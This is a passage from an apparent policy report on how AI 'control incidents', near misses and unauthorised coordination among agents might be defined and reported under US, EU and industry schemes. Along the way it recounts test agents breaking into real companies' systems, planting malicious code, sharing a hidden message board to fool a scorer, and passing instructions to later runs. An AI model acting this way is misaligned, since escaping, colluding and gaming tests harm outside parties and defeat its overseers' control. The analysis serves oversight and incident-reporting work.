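On 9 October, a week before the three agencies published their guidance, the White House's Super Intelligence Force made a much blunter demand. Anthropic had told the State Department about the visa applications the day before, and the task force responded with a statement to Axios that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays Axios' account that the task force called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

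The task force probably could not create such an obligation. When Trump announced it on 4 October, he did not say what authority it would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It did assign one of its leaders, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.

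Two days later Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said that developers were responsible if their products hacked someone's website. But MeriTalk also reports that he used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that disclosure was not already compulsory.

In November the emphasis moved from threats to incentives, though accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report that the task force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. OpenAI might have benefited from the relief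 Bloomberg describes after the Hugging Face breach, whereas only Hugging Face would have benefited under Geller's account.

Geller's version seems more likely because it matches the administration's own statement about the meeting on 12 November, as reported in Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials discussed how providers of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Michael also spoke of "progress" on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, but the account gives no details of them.

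On 3 December the task force and the companies that had signed the White House's AI accord in September met and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors and announce a process for internal controls by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have a committee of each board review compliance, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways", which is close to preventing control incidents. The four deadlines don't include one for telling the government when the controls fail.

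### Which of these instruments bind anyone

None of them does so directly. The agencies' practices are voluntary, and National Law Review notes that the document is expressly not legal or compliance guidance. SAFE and the claims-based definition are proposals. The White House has called disclosure an obligation without citing a law that requires it, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

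Several bipartisan bills in Congress could change this by making incident reporting mandatory, but none had become law when Tam, in *United States*, surveyed them in the autumn. One Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Coverage would depend on what a company sells and to whom, so the same escape could be reportable at one AI company but not at another.

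The control-incident definition may still acquire some legal force through other routes. A lawyer who advises on such matters, writing in National Law Review, expects it to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that parties demand in lawsuits, and expects courts to measure a company's conduct against the ten practices. This forecast is plausible. For example, a hospital that buys an agent could use the voluntary definition in its contract and require the supplier to report every control incident within two days, which would make reporting a binding duty.

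Such a contract protects only the parties to it. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic, and Hugging Face had none that required OpenAI to report stray agents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the AI companies' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The task force's 120 days, counted from its first meeting, end on 12 February 2027. Its recommendations may show whether the federal government intends to add its own rule.

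## Near miss: an event that could have caused harm

The US agencies that defined control incidents also invite companies to report near misses, and other proposals would require these reports. Companies need to know how close to an incident an event must come to count as a near miss, because almost any action by an agent could lead to harm in some imaginable circumstances. Older fields have used four kinds of rule: a measured distance, a list of warning events, an estimated probability of disaster, and a general phrase such as "could have".

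### Four ways to define closeness

The simplest rule comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a near mid-air collision as an incident in which two aircraft came less than 500 feet apart, so that a collision was possible, or in which a pilot or crew member reports a collision hazard. Anyone with radar data can check the distance without having to judge what might have happened next. The 500-foot threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since two slow aircraft whose pilots can see each other may be safe at 400 feet, while two jets on crossing paths may be in danger at 600. The second half of the definition covers the jets if a pilot or crew member reports the hazard.

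The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, instead lists events that aircraft operators must report to it immediately, even if nobody is hurt. These events, set out in section 830.5 of its rules, include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar list for power reactors. Under the long-standing text of section 50.72 of its regulations, a plant has four hours to report that it has begun a shutdown required by its operating limits, and eight hours to report serious damage to one of its main safety barriers. One entry uses "could have" wording, but it applies only to a few named functions, such as shutting down the reactor and removing its heat.

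A list is easy to apply because an engineer only has to match what happened to an entry. But it contains only the failures its writers thought of. For example, few people drafting a list for AI in 2025 would have included agents using a software repository as a message board.

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, also estimates how close each event at a plant came to disaster by calculating the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage. Analysts use a model of the plant's pumps, valves, generators and staff, with a probability of failure for each. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed. Whatever worked keeps its usual probability of failure, because it might not work next time. The result is called the conditional core damage probability.

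When a fault persists without triggering another event, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For example, if a plant normally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, a broken backup generator might raise this to 5 in 100,000. If the generator stays broken for three months, the increase is a quarter of 4 in 100,000, or 1 in 100,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the increase is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000, so the broken generator is a precursor but not a significant one.

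One event above the higher threshold occurred at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC took about three years to reach its final figure for the increase in probability, about 6 in 1,000. The method is good for ranking events after an investigation but far too slow to trigger a first report. Plants instead report according to the list, and the programme draws most of its cases from their reports.

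The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, transport and health care, defines a near miss in Article 6 as an event that "could have compromised" the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, but that was prevented or did not materialise. The definition sets no numerical threshold or degree of likelihood. This vagueness causes few problems because reporting near misses is voluntary, and under Article 30 a voluntary report may not create new obligations for the company that files it. Potential harm also matters for compulsory reporting, which covers significant incidents. An incident is significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, even if it has not yet done so.

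According to *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, even specialists are unclear about what counts as a near miss in cybersecurity. The paper proposes four categories, which depend partly on whether a person or a system stopped the attack. The distinction is useful for agents too. If a firewall blocks an agent, the operator learns that the firewall works, but if a stranger who becomes suspicious blocks it, the operator learns that its own controls had already failed.

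### The US definition and SAFE

According to National Law Review's summary, the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This wording is closest to that of NIS2 but somewhat stricter, because a reasonably foreseeable risk has to be more than a bare possibility. Because the definition uses "or", most cases depend on whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable, which is a looser test than the fairly tight one of imminence. Lawyers have long argued in negligence suits about what is reasonably foreseeable.

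The US definition also differs in what the event nearly became. In aviation and nuclear power, a near miss is an event that almost led to a collision or a damaged core. Under the guidance, it is an event that almost became a control incident, which requires only a significant departure from the operator's limits, not harm. If the dental practice's agent fills a basket with gloves and reaches the payment page, but the session expires before it can pay, that could be a near miss. If the order goes through and the wholesaler cancels it before any money moves, it is a control incident, although the OECD would call it only a hazard.

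This means the definition covers very early events. Some of Anthropic's tests ran with internet access that the company had not intended. If Claude never used that access in a run, no control was compromised, but the risk was foreseeable because the same fault led to break-ins in other runs. Read literally, the definition counts every such run as a near miss, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

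According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance suggests placing "canaries" in test environments to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that an agent has no legitimate reason to touch. An engineer can check a log to see whether an agent touched one. The agencies recommend canaries for detection, but a reporting rule could also use contact with one as a trigger, which would make the test more precise.

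SAFE, the reporting scheme that an industry alliance proposed in August, is closer to a list. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), its members would report unauthorised access to a third party's system, breaches of confidential information, and an agent's continued probing of a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Probing would be reportable even if it failed, so it is in effect a listed precursor, although the draft treats it as an incident. Members would also report "certain near misses", but unless the final text defines which ones, each member will have to decide for itself.

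The alliance may well do so, because the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as the start of an open discussion. Membership is a bigger problem. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in most of the 2026 cases, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that neither company belonged to the alliance when it published the draft, so even a perfect definition would not have obliged them to report anything.

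### The refused code under each rule

In the UK test, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected an agent's malicious code. The definitions differ on whether this was a near miss, though most people would call it one.

| Definition | What someone has to establish | Result for the refused code |
|---|---|---|
| Measured distance | How far the event was from harm | Near miss if one remaining safeguard is close enough |
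| Listed precursors | Whether the event matches an entry | Near miss only if the list includes attempts to plant code |
| Estimated probability | How likely harm was, given the attempt | Probably a near miss, but the figures would be guesses |
| "Could have" (NIS2 wording) | Whether data or services could have been compromised | Near miss |
| US guidance | Whether the event fell short of a control incident | Not a near miss, because it was already an incident |
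| SAFE | Whether it is one of the "certain near misses" | Unclear |

Distance in feet has no meaning in software, but one can count the safeguards that remained. The maintainer's decision was the last check before the code entered the project, though someone might still have caught it before users installed it. A limit of one remaining safeguard would therefore include this event. But safeguards vary in strength, and this method would count a tired volunteer the same as a well-built firewall. The other half of the FAA's rule may be more useful for agents, because accepting reports from people who saw that something was wrong doesn't require measuring anything. Both the maintainer and the member of the public who opened a suspicious file in an isolated environment could have made such a report.

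A list of incidents works if it has the right entry, but SAFE's incidents, as Axios describes them, don't obviously fit this case. The agent proposed its code through a channel open to everyone, so it had not accessed the project's systems without authorisation, and AISI stopped the runs soon after noticing something wrong.

An analyst applying the NRC's method would treat the refusal as uncertain, because another maintainer might have accepted the code. Suppose one maintainer in ten would accept it, half of such code would reach users before anyone spotted it, and half of those cases would cause serious damage. The probability of serious damage is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 in 1,000. If the first probability were instead 1 in 100 and the other two were 1 in 10 each, the result would be 1 in 10,000. Both results exceed the NRC's lower threshold, but only the first would make the event a significant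 precursor.

These inputs are invented, and a company's estimates would not be much better, because nobody has reliable figures on how often maintainers accept malicious code from agents. The NRC can do the calculation because engineers have decades of data on pumps and valves. The NRC's thresholds would not suit agent incidents either, since a damaged reactor core is usually far worse than a compromised software package.

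The event in the British test would readily count as a near miss under the NIS2 wording, although the directive doesn't cover that test. But a crude attempt that no competent maintainer would have accepted would count too. The wording requires only that an event could have caused harm, which is a low bar for an agent trying to plant malicious code.

The US result follows from the definition, although it looks odd. The agent had already gone well beyond its task when it contacted the maintainer, so this was a control incident whatever the maintainer decided. A company following the guidance would still report it, but under a different heading. However, a regulator comparing US and European near-miss statistics would find the UK test in only one set.

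### Forty-three reports or 82,000

The wording also determines how many reports arrive. Anthropic's first review found six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. AISI found ten out of 122 in which agents had targeted real people or organisations. Scaled up to a million runs, the figures are:

- 6 ÷ 141,006 × 1,000,000 ≈ 43 reports
- 10 ÷ 122 × 1,000,000 ≈ 82,000 reports

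If an official needs an hour to read each report, 43 reports take about a week. At 1,800 working hours a year, 82,000 reports would occupy about 45 people full time.

The second rate is about 1,900 times the first, and chance cannot explain such a gap. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 16 to 93 per million for Anthropic and roughly 45,000 to 144,000 per million for AISI. AISI's runs were not fully independent, since later agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left, but accounting for this would not bring the two rates close together.

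The rates are so different mainly because they measure different things. Anthropic's six were runs in which an agent got into someone's systems or had its malicious package run on them. AISI also counted failed attempts, including the refused code. AISI deliberately left internet access on, while Anthropic's 141,006 runs probably included many in which the agent could not reach outside systems. The two organisations tested different sets of models on different tasks, and nearly all the actions AISI counted came from one model. Anthropic searched old transcripts, whereas AISI examined a small experiment in detail. Eurasia Review warns against reading AISI's numbers as a failure rate for commercially available AI.

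The rate also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents, which gives a rate of 21 per million. If each of AISI's 19 actions needed its own report, the rate would rise to about 156,000 per million.

Legislators therefore cannot use these rates to predict the workload that a given threshold would create. They can still decide whether failed attempts count and whether related actions belong in one report. A workable rule would require a separate report for each effort that reached a real outside party, successful or not, and periodic totals for attempts that the operator's own controls stopped. For AISI's test, this rule would require at most ten reports, and probably fewer.

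The totals would need to come with the number of runs, how many of them had internet access, and whether the developer's filters were on. Otherwise, an organisation that removes the safeguards, watches closely and finds ten events in 122 runs would seem far more dangerous than one that barely monitors its runs.

### GovAI's proposal and the objections to it

In September, a month before the US guidance appeared, GovAI recommended making near-miss reports mandatory. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, bases the argument on the Hugging Face breach. The investigations of that breach were voluntary and limited in scope but still produced concrete lessons about what developers must change. No existing rule guarantees that the next failure will produce similar lessons. California's threshold did not cover the breach, and the EU does not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share lessons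 with their competitors, so the next important failure could happen without anyone else learning from it.

The same argument applies to near misses. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the agent's behavior up to that point would have been the same, and so would the lesson about the model. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports in SAFE, because an agent that "probes a boundary and fails never gets published", as he told Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. He adds that there is often no software flaw to patch when an agent misbehaves, so the existing system for announcing security flaws doesn't help. Near-miss reports can also show what stopped the harm, and other operators can copy that safeguard.

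GovAI also recommends that the rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that independent investigators examine both incidents and near misses if they are serious enough. To encourage early and candid reports, it recommends that governments pilot safe harbours, rules that protect a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions.

The most obvious objection to a duty to report near misses is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. There is little sign of this so far among the events that companies have disclosed. A security executive writing in TechRadar put the number of unauthorised actions by agents at four large developers at over 80 between July and October, or about 20 a month. But companies mostly disclosed these after something had visibly gone wrong, and requiring them to report near misses would bring in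 many more.

The quality of the reports may be a worse problem than their number. According to ISHN's *How to improve your near miss reporting*, many workplace near-miss systems collect trivial events, such as paper cuts, and events too serious or too widely witnessed to hide. The reports in between are missing because the systems inadvertently punish people for filing them. An AI developer could likewise report thousands of blocked connections and leave out the one time an agent almost got through. If developers reported blocked connections as periodic totals, officials wouldn't receive a separate report for each one, but only an audit would reveal the missing case.

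Another objection is that identifying a near miss requires guessing what would have happened. This is a decisive argument against making the NIS2 wording compulsory, because a company could not know what it had to report and an authority could hardly punish it for guessing wrong. The objection is much weaker against a list of reportable events. An entry such as "An agent contacted a real person or system outside the test" requires no guesswork, and it covers the refused code. The list would soon be out of date, so it would need regular revision and a voluntary channel for events it leaves out. Aviation and nuclear power already work roughly like this, with lists of what operators must report and other programmes for the rest.

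The most serious objection is that a near-miss report can be used against the company that files it. The SAFE alliance would have members preserve prompts, records of the agents' actions, permissions and credentials, but its draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned newsletter article, points out that the same records could therefore reach a plaintiff's lawyer. Axios also found no formal safe harbour in the draft. SAFE is relying on cybersecurity's habit of sharing threat intelligence, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

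That habit is a weak basis for reporting one's own mistakes, because security teams mostly share information about people who attacked them, which does them little harm. A near-miss report on an agent describes what the company did wrong. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives developers a concrete reason to worry, because the complaint cites several escapes that OpenAI itself had disclosed to investigators.

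### What NASA's immunity covers

Supporters of SAFE and of safe harbours both cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using it in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once flew through the corner of a restricted zone around a busy airport because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had permission to enter. No one was harmed, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day. He reported it because he trusted NASA with the truth and because filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

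The immunity goes beyond limiting how the report can be used. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation but will waive the penalty. The waiver applies only to inadvertent violations that the pilot reports within ten days. It excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026). Repeat offenders are pilots with earlier findings against them, so a pilot doesn't lose protection just by filing many reports.

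These limits would suit a safe harbour for AI near misses quite well. The UK test would probably qualify, since AISI had not meant its agents to contact real people, found no resulting harm, and published its account a week after discovery. The Hugging Face breach would not qualify, because it did damage and would therefore count as an accident. A developer could not escape liability for such a breach by reporting it quickly, and victims would keep their claims.

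The ten-day limit would need adjusting, because a pilot usually knows at once that something has gone wrong, while a developer may find out months later. The period should start when the developer discovers the event, but then a developer could avoid the deadline by never searching its transcripts.

SAFE resembles NASA's system less than its supporters suggest. Its reports would go to the alliance rather than an independent public body, and governments would take part only as observers. Accascina objects to this and also wants the lessons to be public by default. NASA keeps individual reports confidential but publishes a database and safety bulletins that any pilot can read. If SAFE's findings stayed among its members, a small developer outside the alliance could repeat a mistake the members already knew about.

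Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, argues that lawmakers would struggle to justify immunity for AI companies after a summer of escaped agents. He also argues that AI lacks aviation's independent monitoring, since air traffic controllers can see an aircraft enter a forbidden zone whether or not the pilot reports it. Accascina concedes the point but replies that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

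Flores's comparison explains much of why the aviation bargain works. A pilot who stays silent may be found out anyway, so immunity is a good reason to report. An AI developer often runs very little risk of being found out, so immunity gives it little reason to report. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its July disclosures had not noticed the break-ins, and a failed attempt leaves even less for an outsider to notice.

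So a safe harbour would have to leave developers worse off if they stay silent. One option is to penalise a developer when someone else uncovers a reportable near miss that it knew about but didn't report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which proposed liability protection for developers in 2024, suggested another option for a voluntary scheme, in which developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The deposit gives a company a reason to keep reporting even when nobody is watching, though someone still has to check whether its reports are complete.

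## Unauthorised coordination: several agents acting together

The definitions of incident and near miss are the same however many agents are involved. But METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached milestones together that none of them could have reached alone. Unauthorised coordination may therefore be a warning sign before anyone is harmed, and a reporting rule could treat it that way.

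### Coordination, teamwork and coincidence

Unauthorised coordination means that two or more agents adapt their actions to one another through a channel, or for a purpose, that at least one of their operators did not permit. It has four elements:

- two or more agents, which may be copies of the same model;
- a channel, such as messages, shared files or traces that one agent leaves in the environment and another finds;
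- mutual adaptation, meaning that each agent acts partly on what the others do or will probably do;
- no permission from at least one operator for the channel or the purpose.

Suppose several dental practices each use an agent to compare glove prices. The agents find a public document and start using it to share the confidential discounts that wholesalers have offered them. Each agent then uses the others' figures to decide which wholesaler to ask next. Each agent is still doing its task of comparing prices, and none has bought anything or broken into anything. But this is unauthorised coordination, because no practice allowed its agent to pool quotes with other practices.

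Agents don't have to be active at the same time to coordinate. In the UK test, one agent wrote instructions telling later agents how to reuse its accounts and files, and the later agents followed them. This is a borderline case of mutual adaptation because the earlier agent could not react to agents that had not started yet. But a definition that excluded it would miss an easy way for agents to cooperate across separate runs.

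*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to.

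Agents can do a lot of damage through miscoordination or conflict, without coordinating. In one experiment in Hammond and colleagues' report, one model had learned the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another had learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The report also describes simulations of conflict in which language models shared fishing grounds, pastures or the right to pollute. The most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. A trigger for unauthorised coordination would miss both kinds of failure, so it could supplement a trigger based on harm but not replace it.

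Collusion is the closest of the three to unauthorised coordination. In its classic form it is secret and comes at someone else's expense, whereas unauthorised coordination requires neither. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, defines collusion more narrowly, as a malicious, secret agreement. That definition would exclude agents that set up a message board to get better test scores, because wanting to pass a test is hardly malicious.

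Three other kinds of event can look much like unauthorised coordination from outside.

| Event | Do the agents adapt to one another? | Did the operators permit it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised coordination | Yes | At least one did not | OpenAI's agents sharing work on a message board |
| Permitted teamwork | Yes | Yes | An agent handing parts of its task to sub-agents |
| Correlated failure | No | – | Claude Opus 4.7 breaking into the same company in four runs |
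| Accidental cascade | They react to one another, without a joint aim | Usually | Two pricing bots driving up the price of a book |

Permission separates teamwork from unauthorised coordination, but operators can't always list the permitted contacts in advance. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the agent in charge of a task may not choose its sub-agents until it is running. The operator therefore has to permit a kind of contact, such as "any sub-agent that you start yourself", rather than particular pairs of agents.

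In a correlated failure, several agents make the same error without interacting, because they share a model or a setting. Anthropic's four runs went wrong in the same way because the invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic reported no contact between the runs, but the company they broke into could still reasonably have suspected a coordinated campaign.

In a cascade, each agent reacts to the previous agent's output as its operator intended, but nobody wanted the combined result. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing bots on Amazon that responded to each other's prices in 2011 until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Both sellers had permitted their bots to react to competitors, so this wasn't unauthorised coordination.

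### The message board without the breach

OpenAI's agents could have built their message board and divided up work there without ever touching an outside system. That is close to what OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when they found a message board and advised that the test could continue.

| Rule | Is the board alone reportable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No high-risk system and no listed harm |
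| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | No | No listed harm and no serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | No injury or catastrophe, and no deception that clearly raises catastrophic risk |
| US guidance on control incidents | Probably, but voluntary | OpenAI meant the agents to work alone |
| SAFE | Not as an incident, perhaps as a near miss | No outside system and no confidential information |

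How the agents kept the board running could change the answer under the Code. In early July, someone or something gained administrator control of the shared software repository. If an agent did this, OpenAI would have had to consider whether the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach. Any duty to report would then come from the takeover itself. If the agents had exchanged the same messages in a file they were allowed to edit, OpenAI would have nothing to report.

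The deception branch of SB 53 comes closest to covering this case, because hundreds of the agents were trying to fool a scorer. An official could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in a deception are more dangerous than one agent deceiving alone, but SB 53 contains no method for comparing the two.

The federal definition of a control incident fits much better, because joining the board went against OpenAI's plan for each agent to work alone. That leaves the question of whether the action was significant, which is easy to answer for 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages and files but much harder for two agents sharing the location of a missing file. The agencies' example of unauthorised contact with outsiders doesn't help, because agents in the same test are not outsiders to their operator, though another company's agent would be.

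The federal guidance deals with coordination more directly in its advice on what to do after an incident, which is that operators should investigate similar agents for involvement, pause them and remove any hidden communication channels. But the number of agents isn't part of the definition, so a report about the board would go under the same heading as one about a single agent that made an unauthorised payment.

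All incidents under SAFE involve someone else's system or confidential information, so a board inside OpenAI's own test network would count only if the final text listed it as a near miss. The scheme would not have bound OpenAI anyway, because it had not joined the alliance.

So coordination alone triggers no mandatory report under any of these rules. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements. The board is a harder case for lawmakers because they would have to require a report before there was a victim.

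The DseWiki case suggests that the question arises in practice. Agents there also shared a noticeboard without causing a harm that clearly meets the EU's definition, but unlike the imagined board, theirs was on someone else's site.

### The case against Article 73, premise by premise

In January 2026, months before the Hugging Face breach, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argued that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 contains a loophole. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published Hammond and colleagues' report, so their article is not independent support for it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

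1. AI agents will increasingly interact with other agents, and some of the most serious risks come from these interactions.
2. An interaction can cause harm without a failure in any one system.
3. Harm can also build up over many occurrences.
4. The draft guidance assumes a single system, a single occurrence and a simple link between cause and harm.
5. The guidance will therefore miss some serious incidents, or leave nobody accountable for them, unless the Commission changes it.

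The events of 2026 support the first premise. For the second, the article cites petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. This is good evidence that harm can arise without a faulty system, but a poor example of a gap in the guidance. Petrol pricing is unlikely to be a high-risk use under the Act, and higher prices are not on the list of harms, so the Commission could rewrite the guidance completely without making this case reportable.

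The claim about causation is too strong. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act covers incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to harm, and Article 73 requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. The wording doesn't require the intermediate step to be human. If an agent that plans treatments replaced the doctor in the Commission's example of the misread medical image, the misreading would still be an indirect cause of the patient's injury.

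Now suppose that neither system makes a mistake. The imaging system gives the size of a tumour in millimetres and the planning agent reads it as centimetres, each as its documentation states, so the patient gets the wrong dose. The words "directly or indirectly" don't help here, because the definition first requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and each system did what its provider said it would. The draft guidance counts "unexpected system behaviour" as a malfunction, so the case could be included, but each provider could still blame the other. Pustozerova and colleagues describe the same difficulty, in which every component performs as expected and the fault lies in how they interact.

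Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour. Adding one sentence could do that, and would settle the tumour case.

Large groups of agents raise another causal problem, because the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the incident. If 700 agents attack a company and 100 would have been enough, no single agent was necessary. This hardly matters when one company runs all 700, since it can't avoid responsibility by dividing up its own activity. But if 70 companies each ran ten of the agents, every company could truthfully say that the attack would have succeeded without its agents. An authority could partly answer this by pointing to the phrase "in the same form", because a smaller attack might have taken a different course.

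The article's best example of harm that builds up is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Its other examples are less suitable. State-linked hackers divided an attack, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. The harm was cumulative, but people planned the attack, so it shows little about agents coordinating on their own. The article also cites the Russian network Pravda, which got pro-Kremlin claims into several AI models. Models that repeat the same false claim because they took in the same material are closer to a correlated failure.

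The Act has one category that covers repeated conduct, the "widespread infringement". Part of its definition, which the European Commission quotes in its draft, covers the same unlawful practice occurring at the same time in at least three member states, provided the same operator commits it. If three companies' agents caused the same harm, each in a different member state, their conduct would not meet this part of the definition.

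Article 73 instructs the Commission to issue guidance "to facilitate compliance", so the article also overstated the role of that guidance in expecting it to become legally binding in August 2026. The Commission can explain the harms listed in the Act but cannot add the new categories the critics propose, "systemic" and "non-physical" harm. The list already covers some non-physical harm, because it includes harm to fundamental rights. Adding the rest would require amending the Act. The critics also want reporting channels for whistleblowers and outside researchers. These would help more in detecting unauthorised coordination than a longer list of harms would, since it was outsiders who linked the wiki edits to thousands of agents.

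Pustozerova and colleagues identify a more basic limit in Article 73, which requires reports of harm but not of an agent's compromise. Unauthorised coordination that causes no harm is likewise not reportable. Pustozerova and colleagues also treat Article 73 as applying from 2 August 2026 despite the Omnibus. If that date is right, the gap already matters for companies with high-risk systems.

### Adding up small losses

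EU cybersecurity law already has a rule for combining small incidents. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024), also known as Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, applies NIS2 to cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other kinds of digital business. Under Article 4, the European Commission treats incidents that are individually too small to report as one significant incident if they meet all of these conditions:

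- they have occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the regulation's test for financial loss.

The European Commission set that test at a direct loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. A loss the incident could have caused also counts, so a company can't leave out a payment just because its bank stopped the transfer.

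This rule specifies when a series of small failures becomes one reportable incident, which most AI definitions leave open. But it combines incidents only within a single company. Suppose 60 agents each cause a loss of €10,000 for the same reason, for a total of €600,000. Assume that the regulation covers the companies operating them, that each company bears the losses of its own agents, and that each has a turnover of at least €10 million, so the €500,000 limit applies.

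| Number of operators | Agents per operator | Loss per operator | Report required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | €600,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | €300,000 | No |
| 3 | 20 | €200,000 | No |
| 6 | 10 | €100,000 | No |

With three operators, each one sees a loss of €200,000, and none has to report if each has a turnover of €4 million or more, although the total is well above the limit. An operator with a turnover of €3 million would have a limit of €150,000 and would have to report. Even two operators are enough to keep the loss from being reported.

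The example also fails if someone else bears the loss. The regulation counts the company's own direct loss, so if the 60 agents had each cost an outside wholesaler €10,000, the operators' total under this test could be zero. This is a serious weakness in shared environments, where the affected party is often someone with no connection to the operator.

Financial firms have a similar rule. The European Commission combines a firm's recurring incidents if, among other conditions, they occurred at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. The Commission then requires the firm to report the relevant information in aggregated form. Neither provision combines one bank's incidents with another's.

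The simplest fix would be to lower the limit, but it would have to be lower still when more operators share a loss. The limit must be below €200,000 to catch the €600,000 loss if three operators share it equally, and below €50,000 if 12 do. At that level, a large cloud provider would be reporting ordinary billing errors.

A better solution is for operators to send periodic totals of their smaller losses, with the apparent cause, to a recipient that can add them up. SAFE would do something similar for its members, since the alliance plans to flag control failures that recur among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). In the EU, Pustozerova and colleagues note that a provider whose system runs on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. This lets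 the AI Office see incidents across countries, but only those that already count as serious. Totals can also mislead. If operators use a vague label such as "agent error", the recipient will combine unrelated losses and report a pattern that doesn't exist.

The losses would be the same whether the 60 agents had coordinated or made the same mistake independently. But coordination could give an operator a reason to report without knowing the total. If the operator found that its 20 agents had acted on messages from agents elsewhere, it would know that its €200,000 loss was probably only part of the total.

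### Agreement and parallel conduct

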